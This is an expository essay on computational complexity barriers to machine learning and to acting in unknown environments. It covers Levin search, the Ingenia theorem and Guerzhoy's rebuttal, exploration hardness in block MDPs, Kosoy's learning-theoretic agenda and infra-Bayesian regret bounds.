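An inductive bias can shorten the search. Levin search gives a program of l bits a 2^−l share of the computing time, but Schmidhuber describes versions that start from any probabilities P. The search then takes about 1/P times as long as the successful program. For a 100-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, Levin search needs about 10^33 steps. If earlier experience raises the program's probability from 2^−100 to one in a million, or about 2^−20, the search needs only about 10^9 steps. At a billion steps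 per second, that takes about one second instead of 4 × 10^16 years.

Some of this bias can come from earlier problems. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that Levin search has inspired practical methods that are optimal only within a limited set of programs and slow the solution down very little. The solver it describes saves the programs that solved earlier tasks. According to Schmidhuber, it spends half its time on programs that build on the latest success and the other half on programs that start fresh, so unhelpful earlier solutions slow it down by only a small constant factor.

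A bias that strongly favors the wrong programs can make the search take far longer. If it gives the right 100-bit program a probability of 10^−40, the search takes ten billion times longer than it would with a bias only toward shortness. Sterkenburg argues more generally that every learning algorithm needs assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. A limited agent can therefore learn quickly in environments that fit its bias, but a source such as evolution, a programmer or long training has to supply that bias, which also takes computing time.

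## Does complexity theory rule out learning human-level intelligence?

If standard encryption is secure, no polynomial-time learner, whatever its inductive bias, can learn every function that a small, fast program computes. In a 1994 journal paper, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that, assuming ciphers such as RSA are hard to break, no polynomial-time learner can learn all logical formulas of moderate size, or all shallow networks of simple threshold units. This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing.

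### Why examples may not be enough

The simplest illustration is a *pseudorandom function*, which takes an input and a secret key and quickly returns a bit. Without the key, no fast program can tell its outputs from coin tosses. Cryptographers can build such a function from any one-way function.

Suppose the key has 128 bits, and a learner knows everything about the function except the key. It sees random inputs, each with its one-bit output. After 150 examples, the probability that even one wrong key still fits is about one in four million, so the data almost certainly determine the function. But trying every key could take about ten trillion years, even at a billion billion keys per second.

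A much faster learner would break the cipher. Suppose a sealed box contains either the keyed function or a table filled in by tossing coins. Someone trains the learner on the box's outputs for some inputs, then tests it on others. With the coin-toss table, the learner will be right about half the time whatever it does. If it were right 51% of the time with the keyed function, 100,000 tests would be enough to tell which of the two was in the box. But by definition, no fast program can tell a secure pseudorandom function from a random table.

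A neural network of moderate size can compute any function that a fast program computes, so some setting of its weights reproduces the keyed function perfectly. Training will not find that setting, yet it does find good weights for recognising speech and predicting how proteins fold. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) start from this mismatch in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*. They assume that prediction from labelled examples is easy, as it often is in practice, and ask whether learning to act is then easy too.

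### When exploring is harder than predicting

Their environments are *block MDPs*, in which the agent receives rich observations of a simple underlying process. The parcel robot's camera might produce millions of different pictures, while the depot is always in one of only 20 situations, such as "gripper empty" or "belt jammed". Each picture contains enough information to identify the situation, but the robot doesn't know at first how to do this.

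In the prediction task, the robot gets pictures with labels that depend only on the situation, and has to predict the labels of new pictures. In the exploration task, it has to find a set of policies that reach every situation about as reliably as possible. Nobody labels the situations, and the pictures the robot sees depend on what it does, so it may never see most of the depot if it never changes its behaviour.

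Golowich and colleagues proved that exploration can take far more computing. For any fixed power C, there is a family of block MDPs in which exploring takes at least

(H × A × S × log|Φ|)^C

times as long as predicting. H is the number of steps in an episode, A the number of actions, S the number of underlying situations, and Φ the set of possible ways to read the observations. If the product in brackets were 1,000 and C were 3, the factor would be a billion. The comparison uses only the kinds of data that an agent could collect in those environments, which seems fair.

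The proof builds on the panel of switches and a lamp from Raz's study of memory, but now the lamp is sometimes wrong. Treating trials as equations no longer works, because if the lamp is wrong one time in ten, the probability that 1,000 trials are all correct is about 10^−46. Cryptographers call this problem *learning parities with noise*, and they believe it gets much harder as the error rate approaches one half. In the environments that Golowich and colleagues constructed, a method for solving the low-noise problem is enough to make predictions, but an agent that could explore efficiently could also solve a high-noise version.

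Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for pursuing a reward works in every block MDP, even if it can call a perfect prediction routine at any time. Good prediction is necessary for acting well in these environments, but not sufficient.

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) shows that, under a mild technical condition, a routine that makes predictions from two observations at once is both necessary and sufficient for exploring block MDPs. Such a routine could estimate, for example, how likely it is that the robot pressed a certain button between one picture and the next.

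The requirement is weaker if the agent can return to any observation it has already seen and try something else, as a program can in a simulator or a saved game. Prediction from single observations is then enough. So a simulator can make the computation easier, as well as making experience easier to get. But in *low-rank MDPs*, a broader class in which an observation can reflect a mixture of hidden features, Rohatgi and Foster found cryptographic evidence that the corresponding kind of prediction is not enough, even when the agent can return to earlier observations.

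### What these results assume

All these hardness results are conditional. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If P equalled NP, a learner could find secret keys quickly, and the barriers above would disappear.

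Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) still discussed it as an open Millennium Prize problem in June 2026. A proof that they differ would not be enough to establish the cryptographic results, which need problems that are hard for typical, randomly chosen keys. A problem can be NP-hard because of a few very difficult cases. The work on exploration also relies on the specific assumption that noisy parities are hard to learn.

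### The Ingenia theorem

None of this refers to people, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024): that creating human-like or human-level intelligence by learning from human data is intractable. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, but they argue that nobody can find it in a realistic amount of time.

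They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample pairs of situations and human behaviours from a distribution D. Her data contain no errors and no sampling bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task *AI-by-Learning*. Given a maximum program length K, she has to find a program A that fits within K and satisfies

Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

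Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is how often random guessing would succeed. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If a person might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With 10,000-bit situations and a margin of 1/n, Dr. Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. She also needs only a similarly small probability of finding such a program.

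The *Ingenia theorem* is that no polynomial-time method can do this. The proof starts from a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone supplies samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, along with a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- In the perfect case, some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right label.
- In the chance case, no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right more than a negligible amount above half the time. For n = 10,000, the excess might be at most 2^−100.

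The cases are very different, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable, assuming that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, solves every problem in NP.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that if Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, it could be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. They treat each n-bit string as a situation and its label as the human behaviour, set K equal to k, and run the method. They then test the resulting program on fresh samples. A million samples are easily enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. Because the method may succeed only occasionally, they repeat the procedure many times and keep the best program. If it clearly beats chance, the answer is the perfect case, because no program that short could do so in the chance case. Otherwise, the answer is the chance case. The whole procedure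 takes polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast method.

The argument depends on the length limit because a program longer than k bits might still beat 50% in the chance case, so its success wouldn't rule that case out. The theorem is therefore about finding a program within a limit that may be only just large enough. The reduction doesn't show that the task stays hard for an engineer with plenty of spare memory. Similarly, Rohatgi and Foster note that many learning problems are NP-hard if the answer must have a prescribed form, but that theorists think prediction is unlikely to be NP-hard when the learner may use any form. Cryptography still makes some functions hard to predict in any form, so relaxing the length limit would weaken the theorem but wouldn't make everything learnable.

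Van Rooij and colleagues argue from the theorem that existing AI systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations, and that systems which seem human-like have not been tested critically enough. They also argue that dividing the mind into separate abilities would not help. If engineers could efficiently build and combine all the parts, they would have an efficient way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

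### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D has two meanings in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time. A method that learns well from human data might fail completely on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, and the reduction would then fail at the step that runs Dr. Ingenia's method on that data.

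The proof does work if Dr. Ingenia's method must succeed on every such distribution, as the appendix to the original paper requires. But then "AI-by-Learning" is a misleading name for the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Theorists have known since Valiant's work in the 1980s that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions.

Guerzhoy supports the objection by applying the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. The mathematics contains no description of human behaviour, so one can replace "human-like behaviour" with "correct ImageNet labels" throughout. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. To answer a possible reply that the network somehow succeeded at an intractable task, Guerzhoy gives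 a simpler example, deciding whether the average brightness of an image is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner only has to find one threshold, but the same argument would imply that this task is intractable too.

Real data have regularities that rule out most of the distributions the proof allows. For example, natural images have a hierarchical structure, and a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess. These regularities don't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it is.

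He compares the mistake to declaring a particular logic puzzle unsolvable in practice because puzzles of that general type are NP-complete. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of either-or conditions can all be true together. SAT is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm solves it when each condition has at most two alternatives, so one has to examine a particular puzzle to show that it is hard.

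The same point undermines van Rooij and colleagues' claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They made Dr. Ingenia's work easier by giving her perfect data and a very low target, but nobody has shown that this outweighs the added difficulty of requiring a method that works for every distribution. Their argument about combining separate abilities also fails because it relies on the assumption that the theorem already covers the human case.

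### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy thinks the proof could conceivably be repaired, but sees serious barriers. A proof about human behaviour would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. Showing that human behaviour is varied enough to count as almost arbitrary would be a very interesting result, but sampling in polynomial time is far too weak a condition to establish it, because a fast program can generate endless strings that no person would write.

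Another route would be to find an unlearnable part of human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, including encryption algorithms, so some of their behaviour may be as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function. However, human working memory is small, and people usually do long calculations on paper. If the training data include the intermediate steps, learning may be much easier. If the data omit them, the task may become unnatural. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret list of random digits, but this has little to do with intelligence. Guerzhoy also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. People may mostly use known ones, and a learner whose training data contained the code for those algorithms would not have to infer them from inputs and outputs.

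A further difficulty with this second route is that other people cannot predict such encrypted messages either, so a machine that cannot predict them has not fallen short of human ability. The unlearnable part would count against human-level AI only if people learn it from similar experience, or if they are born with it and no feasible training process could supply it.

The remaining barrier to repairing the proof is inductive bias. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs because they are built to apply the same small filters across a whole image. A repaired proof would have to show that no feasible learner has a bias suited to human behaviour. Even if nobody ever finds such a bias, that would not prove that none exists.

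The objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about human-level AI, but it does not affect one of van Rooij and colleagues' aims, which was to challenge the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who makes this claim must show that a tractable procedure exists. Guerzhoy agrees that no such proof exists. But engineers often have good empirical reasons to expect success without a proof, so the lack of one is not much evidence that they will fail.

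### The claim in 2026

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. That June, van Rooij and Guest restated the original conclusion for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that training AI systems up to human-level cognition is intractable, and that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI this way. They called existing systems "decoys" that can look like human minds but are nothing like them. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij said that even with astronomical resources such systems "won't even be able to get close".

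The prediction about the sun doesn't follow even if one accepts the theorem. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as situations become more complex, not how many years a situation of a particular size would take. For instance, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/1000) steps has exponential running time, but at n = 10,000 it takes only about a thousand steps.

The article does not cite Guerzhoy or discuss the difference between arbitrary and human distributions, but its wording became more cautious before publication. The preprint says that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way, while the published version says they "cannot realistically" do so and limits the claim to domain-general behaviour. The preprint does include a footnote saying that AI may predict or mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks.

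That footnote doesn't answer the ImageNet example, even though sorting photographs is a well-circumscribed task, because the proof doesn't distinguish circumscribed tasks from general ones. Its situations are strings of bits and its behaviours can be single bits, so it applies to both kinds of task or to neither. To exempt ImageNet, van Rooij and Guest would need to add a mathematical condition that separates general human behaviour from photograph labels, and prove the theorem again under it.

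Other parts of their case don't depend on the theorem. They point out that people could predict the tides from tables long before anyone understood the moon's gravity. Similarly, a system can predict what people do without explaining how they think, so psychologists have good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind. They also cite experiments in which careful testing exposed differences between AI systems and people. Such experiments can show that a particular system is a poor model of human thought, but they have to be repeated for each new system. They also test only how closely a system resembles people, and an agent that did well across many environments would be generally intelligent even if it made quite different mistakes from a human.

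### One world and the worst case

Complexity theory can show that no fast method finds a good program for every distribution. Such a worst-case theorem covers an infinite family of problems, whereas humans live in one world and meet situations of limited size. To show that the search for a good program fails in our world, someone would have to connect our world to a hard family of problems, which the Ingenia theorem does not do.

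The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in arguing that complexity theory gives no practical bounds on the abilities of AI or humans, on the grounds that its results mostly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. Encryption protects real messages using keys of a fixed length, and it works for keys chosen at random, not just for rare difficult ones. An agent whose reward depends on reading such messages without the key will almost certainly fail, whatever its design. The theory gives practical guidance here because cipher designers deliberately build the hard cases into the task.

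Unlike ciphers, most useful tasks were not designed to be hard to learn. Computational Complexity observes that AI and other advances now provide most of the benefits people expected if P equalled NP, while encryption remains unbroken. This makes sense if useful problems tend to have patterns that a learner can exploit and ciphers are designed to have none.

Evolution produced human-level intelligence, which is another reason to doubt that it is out of reach for every physical process. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if producing beings with human-level language were intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. These are not the only possibilities. One success at a fixed problem size does not show how the required computation grows with size, so it is not evidence about whether P equals NP.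 A simpler explanation is that this case was not among the hardest. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, and it did not learn from records of human behaviour, so its success does not show that Dr. Ingenia's method would be practical.

Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments about language models, once made precise, are about whether a system can learn an ability from a feasible amount of data. Answering that requires knowing which regularities the data contain and which learners can use them. Golowich and colleagues note that even for learning from labelled examples, it is still hard to say exactly what structure in natural data makes the task tractable, and an agent that has to explore needs further structure in how its environment responds to its actions.

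## In which environments can a limited agent learn to act well?

No agent can learn to act well in every environment, even with unlimited computing power. The *no-free-lunch theorems* make a similar point about learning in general. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a version for classification, where a learner sees the right labels for some inputs and has to guess the others. If every possible labelling rule is equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on the unseen inputs as blind guessing, which is 50% with two labels and 90% with ten.

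For example, a depot with four address codes and two chutes has 16 possible rules for which code goes where. Once the robot has seen the right chute for three codes, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the fourth code. If all 16 rules were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, however regular the first three answers looked.

### A bias towards structure

People often cite these theorems as proof that no general-purpose learner exists. Lattimore and Hutter reply that the equal weights are unreasonable. Under equal weights, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence that tomorrow's sky will be blue rather than green, and nearly all the weight falls on rules without any pattern.

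Lattimore and Hutter therefore use the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to rules with short descriptions, and prove that some algorithm then does better than guessing. The advantage in the proof comes entirely from one rule, "every input has label 1". This rule keeps at least a fixed weight however many inputs there are. The description of a rule that differs from it on one or two inputs must specify which ones, so that rule's weight shrinks as the number of inputs grows. A learner that has seen only 1s should therefore expect another 1. The gain may be tiny, and the learner must first see all but a fixed number of the inputs. Lattimore and Hutter call the proposition "extremely weak". They also describe an algorithm that does well on all highly structured problems, but it needs good training data, and a computer can only approach its answers in the limit.

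The reply does show that the theorems leave room for a general-purpose bias, but a limited agent can't use the Solomonoff prior. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a more modest kind of simplicity, a property of a class of rules rather than of any single rule. By a standard calculation, if one of 1,000 candidate rules is perfect, about 230 random examples are enough to find a rule that is at least 95% accurate, with 99% confidence. With 2^1000 candidates, the same calculation gives about 14,000. Because the justification is relative to the class, a small class saves observations only if it contains a rule that works.

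### Small worlds and large ones

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy has built a research programme around finding a class of environments that is both rich and feasible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI and lists what keeps it from being a theory of real agents. The first problem is that real agents have limited computing, and the second is that AIXI has no guarantee for any particular environment. AIXI does best on average over its prior, but we live in only one world, so Kosoy wants regret to grow more slowly than time in every environment of some suitable class. She takes human history as a hint that this is possible, because people evolved to gather berries and run from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets.

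Theorists have shown that a limited agent can learn to act well in small Markov decision processes. The agent keeps a table with a row for each combination of state and action, counts what happened after each, and plans from the counts. Learning and planning both take polynomial time, and an environment with 100 states and five actions needs a table of 500 rows.

Twenty objects that can each be in ten states have 10^20 joint states. An agent that visited a billion new ones every second would need about 3,000 years to see them all. If each object changed independently and had its own controls, the agent could instead learn 20 separate tables of ten states each, or 200 states in all. A realistic learner has to exploit structure of this kind. Kosoy notes that more flexible models are also feasible, such as Markov decision processes in which a modest number of features determines the dynamics,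 but she considers them too limited to describe the real world. They also usually lack a bias toward simple hypotheses, and their guarantees assume that the agent can undo every mistake.

### Traps

Suppose an agent is in a room with two levers and can pull only one of them, once. In one version of the world, the left lever leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the right lever to a reward of −1. In the other version, the rewards are swapped. Before pulling, the agent cannot tell which version it is in.

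An agent that pulls the wrong lever loses two points per step compared with the best policy, so its regret after 1,000 steps is about 2,000. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected regret is about 1,000 in both versions, and no policy can do better in both. Any agent's expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time in at least one version. Since AIXI's prior includes both versions, AIXI can't have a regret bound that covers all computable environments.

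Traps also make planning harder for an agent that gives up on low regret in each world and instead maximises its average reward over its prior. Kosoy points out that when the agent's hypotheses include traps, even approximating the best policy by this measure is NP-hard, and this remains true for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

Real environments contain traps, such as cliffs, but theorists usually assume that there are none. The assumption is even less realistic when other agents are present, because they remember what the agent did to them. Kosoy has proposed two ways to handle traps. In one, the agent starts with some actions it knows are safe and discovers more by exploring these. The parcel robot might learn from slow movements how fast it can safely swing its arm. Theorists would then compare the robot with the best policy it could have discovered this way.

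Her other proposal is a *metacognitive* agent, which can run programs of its choice and learn from their outputs. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so the agent can make mistakes with programs and use what it learns to plan in the outside world. Both proposals depend on knowledge that the agent doesn't get from trial and error, either a list of safe actions or a reasonably good prior about the world. People evolved some of this knowledge, such as a wariness of cliff edges, through many deaths.

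### The password game

A limited agent can fail to learn to act well even in an environment without traps. In Kosoy's *password game*, the agent types a password of fixed length, say 31 bits, into a terminal, one bit per step. The right password opens a state that gives the agent one point per step for as long as it stays there. A wrong password clears the screen, and the agent can try again. The agent gets no other points and no hint about which bits were right.

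Even an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 10^9 attempts on average to find the 31-bit password, which takes more than 1,000 years at one bit per second. Yet the environment is easy to describe, since a complete description needs only the password and a short program for the terminal. An agent that knew the password could also get from any state to any other in only about 60 steps, a number that theorists call the *diameter* of the environment.

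One might have hoped for a regret bound of the form

K^α × τ^β × T^δ, with δ < 1

where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, τ is its diameter, T is the number of steps, and the exponents are constants. The idea is reasonable, because K measures how much information there is to learn. But in the password game K and τ grow only in proportion to the length of the password, while the search time doubles with every extra bit. With an n-bit password, an agent that types for 2^n steps will probably still be locked out, so its regret will be close to 2^n. The bound would allow only 2^(δn) times a fixed power of n, which is far too little once n is large.

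Kosoy suggests separating the structured part of an environment's description from the random part. An agent can learn the terminal's rules because they are structured, but the password is random, so no agent can infer it. The bound could then grow exponentially with the number of random bits but only polynomially with the number of structured ones. This seems the right way to judge a learner, since failing to guess a password, like failing to break a cipher, doesn't make a robot a bad learner. However, the new bound would guarantee almost nothing in environments where many random bits matter for reward.

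### What a usable prior would need

Kosoy's name for the missing piece is a *frugal universal prior*. It would have to meet four requirements:

- It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It includes models sophisticated enough to apply to the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of its history and of the hypothesis's description.
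- If there are no traps, some polynomial-time algorithm learns with low regret.

Kosoy thinks that the requirement about learning is probably stricter than the one about planning. No known prior meets all four:

| Prior over | Favours simple hypotheses | Rich enough | Feasible planning | Feasible learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programs (Solomonoff) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Programs weighted by length and speed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
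| Small MDPs | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes |

Putting a time limit on ordinary programs, as the speed prior does gradually, makes the learner computable but still far too slow. Kosoy suspects that ordinary programs are the wrong language for hypotheses, because a time limit is unrelated to how a program is built from parts. She suggests three other languages.

*Compositional polytope-MDPs* describes a language for building large environments from small ones with two operations. The first combines parts that run side by side, each at its own pace, without affecting each other, such as two conveyor belts in separate halls. The second nests a fast process inside a slow one, as when a single "load the truck" step contains hundreds of grasps. The optimal policy can be found in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description, even if the number of joint states is astronomical. This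 language comes closest to what a frugal prior needs, but it has no regret bounds, and it can't treat objects that affect each other, such as parcels leaning on one another, as separate parts. Kosoy lists adding more operations as further work.

*String machines* describe an environment as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. One can build finite-state machines from these diagrams. One version can express any Turing machine, so researchers would have to restrict it, and it is unclear how much the restricted versions can express. In *infra-Bayesian logic*, a statement corresponds to a set of probability distributions, so a hypothesis can leave some things open. Technical difficulties have prevented a full definition of its most natural form. A simpler form may be easier to compute with than ordinary logic, but this is unsettled.

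Kosoy also thinks it is plausible that deep learning already learns under a frugal universal prior. This would explain why similar neural networks, trained in similar ways, can handle text, images and games. The conjecture is hard to test because nobody has yet written down the prior. Much of the evidence comes from prediction, and exploring can be much harder than predicting. Success on many useful tasks also doesn't show that a network can learn every hypothesis in some rich class with low regret. Kosoy gives the theory of deep learning a lower priority in her own work, partly because many academics already study it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI systems more capable.

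### When every hypothesis is false

An agent with a feasible prior can plan with each of its hypotheses, which usually means it can also simulate them. It can't simulate the real world, so its hypotheses are unlikely to include an exact description of it. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that physical processes involve far more computation than the agent can perform, so any set of hypotheses that includes an exact description of them is intractably large. Learning theorists call an environment *nonrealizable* if it lies outside the learner's set of hypotheses.

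Vinayak Pathak objects that a learner need not be able to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose a black box takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every two points are linked, or the size of the largest group in which no two are. Both numbers are NP-hard to compute. But if the learner submits a network of 100 points that are all linked to each other, the box returns 100 under the first rule and 1 under the second, so the learner can tell which rule it uses. The example correctly shows that a learner can identify a rule without being able to compute its outputs in general. But a learner rewarded for predicting the box's answers would still fail on hard networks, even though it knew the rule.

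A Bayesian agent can act very badly when all its hypotheses are false, because the weights it gives them must still add up to one and may concentrate on a hypothesis that is useless for choosing actions. One response is to accept a loss proportional to the error of the nearest hypothesis. If that hypothesis is off by 1%, the agent may lose an extra 1% of the reward on every step. Appel and Kosoy object that such results typically require the hypothesis to be nearly right in every state, while realistic approximations are often accurate only in a limited region.

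Appel and Kosoy's own answer is *infra-Bayesianism*, which they first presented in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action, so it doesn't have to give exact probabilities for everything. At each step, the environment may follow any distribution in the set, even one chosen to harm the agent. One of their examples is a household robot that can describe the motion of objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can describe people only by a range of possible behaviour.

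The agent values each action by the lowest expected reward that the hypothesis allows. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two slot machines. One pays a point with a probability between 30% and 70%, the other with a probability between 40% and 80%, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 points per step. A Bayesian agent would first have to choose a prior, though Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would lead it to the same machine.

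For a hypothesis M, Appel and Kosoy define regret over T steps as

T × (best guaranteed reward per step under M) − (total reward the agent can expect)

taking the worst environment that is consistent with M. In 1,000 steps the slot-machine agent is sure of an expected 400 points, so its regret is at most zero. It may still earn 300 points less than it could have, if the machine it ignores pays 70% of the time. A comparison with the best policy in hindsight would count this loss, but in some environments of this kind that sort of regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

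Several hypotheses can be true at once, which makes the standard stricter than it looks. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first machine pays at least 60% of the time, and that hypothesis is true, low regret requires the agent's average reward to approach 0.6.

### How much do the guarantees promise?

Critics of infra-Bayesianism argue that its proved guarantees are weak. Suppose each jam on the belt costs the parcel robot four points, and the robot can also lose a point per parcel by waving its arm, which never helps. Its hypotheses give only a lowest and a highest probability of a jam, the same for every parcel. One foolish policy is to wave the arm as long as jams strike exactly every second parcel, and to stop for good once the pattern breaks.

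This policy has low regret under every hypothesis. If a hypothesis rules out a guaranteed jam or a guaranteed clear run, the alternating pattern will almost surely break early, so the robot loses little by waving. If a hypothesis allows any pattern of jams, the worst case is a jam on every parcel, which loses four points each time. With alternating jams, the robot loses only three, including the points lost by waving. The robot therefore meets the standard, but in a depot where jams really do alternate, it will wave its arm forever.

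A richer set of hypotheses removes this particular flaw. If the robot also considers the rule "every second parcel gets through", the worst-case loss under that rule averages two points per parcel. The foolish policy loses three, so its regret now grows by one point per parcel and it fails the test. The rule achieves this even if it leaves the fate of the other parcels unspecified, which is an advantage over ordinary Bayesian hypotheses. But a more complicated pattern can bring the problem back, and nobody has shown that a feasible set of rules covers the patterns an agent would meet in practice. A sensible designer would not build a robot with such an odd habit, but then the robot's good behaviour comes from the design of the algorithm and not from the theorem.

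The guarantees also don't remove the other obstacles. Infra-Bayesian learners still can't have low regret in both versions of the room with two levers, and the theorems mostly concern how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation.

### Results since 2023

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved regret bounds for the simplest setting, in which actions have no lasting effects. It left open when an efficient algorithm exists and how to extend the results to environments with changing states.

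Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper made that extension. In their theory, a good action either earns nearly the best guaranteed reward or produces information that separates the hypotheses, and the regret bounds depend on how hard it is to do one or the other. The agent forms its beliefs by a method that imitates a prediction market. For environments with S states and A actions, and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most about

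H × √(S³ × A × T)

apart from logarithmic factors. When the number of episodes grows a thousandfold, this bound grows about 32-fold, while the best earlier one grew 100-fold. But the bound still depends on the number of states. With 10^20 states, the factor S^1.5 alone is 10^30. Nor is the algorithm efficient, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of this kind remains open.

Kosoy has also studied *ambiguous online learning*, in which a learner may give several answers at once. The learner succeeds if at least one answer is right and none is predictably wrong. This suits a learner whose hypotheses leave some outcomes open, since it doesn't have to choose a single answer when they don't determine one.

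Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent in 2026, for problems without changing states. In their main experiment, one of two slot machines pays 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000 points, far more than it could win back during a run. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world, and plans for the worse case. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that did assign one:

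| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent when its prior was badly wrong, but gave no advantage when the prior was good. In the mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent had about a hundred times the regret of the Bayesian agent, roughly what an agent would lose by playing the worse machine in nearly every round. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, so they have not yet demonstrated the low regret that the theory is meant to achieve.

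In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding application, Kosoy describes the programme's team as two people, herself and Appel, who had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. She was seeking money to hire a third researcher, but the application raised none. One of the group's main aims is now a theory of how learners exploit the way real environments break down into parts. Kosoy expects that exploiting this structure could exponentially reduce both the experience and the computing that learners need. Because so few people are working on the programme, the failure so far to find a frugal universal prior is only weak evidence that none exists.

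## What can a learner with limited computing time extract from data?

Kosoy's proposed regret bound requires a way to separate the structured part of an environment's description from the random part. Neither of the two classical measures of information, Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon entropy, does this. *Shannon entropy* is the average number of bits the best code needs to record an outcome when the probabilities are known. A file of coin tosses scores about as high as possible on both measures, although it contains nothing to learn. Both measures also assume a reader with unlimited computing time.

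*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two quantities that depend on a learner's computing budget. *Epiplexity* is the amount of structure the learner can extract from the data within that budget. *Time-bounded entropy* is the amount of information in the data that still looks random to it.

### The shortest description within a time limit

One way to send data in few bits is to send a model first, meaning a program that gives every possible outcome a probability, and then the data in a code based on those probabilities. An outcome with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, so a good model makes the second part short. From all the models that run within T steps, Finzi and colleagues choose the one that minimises

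|P| + E[ log2( 1 / P(X) ) ]

where |P| is the length of the model in bits, X is the whole dataset, and E is the average over the datasets that the source might produce. For the best model, the first term is the epiplexity S_T and the second is the time-bounded entropy H_T.

Suppose a depot records whether each of a million parcels went north or south, and only three models are available:

| Model | Length of model | Length of data given model | Total |
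|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions equally likely | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,100 bits |
| 90% go north | 150 bits | 469,000 bits | 469,150 bits |
| Probabilities calculated from truck schedules | 5,000 bits | 200,000 bits | 205,000 bits |

If the schedule model is too slow for a learner's budget, the data have an epiplexity of 150 bits for that learner. A larger budget raises the epiplexity of the same data to 5,000 bits and cuts their time-bounded entropy by more than half.

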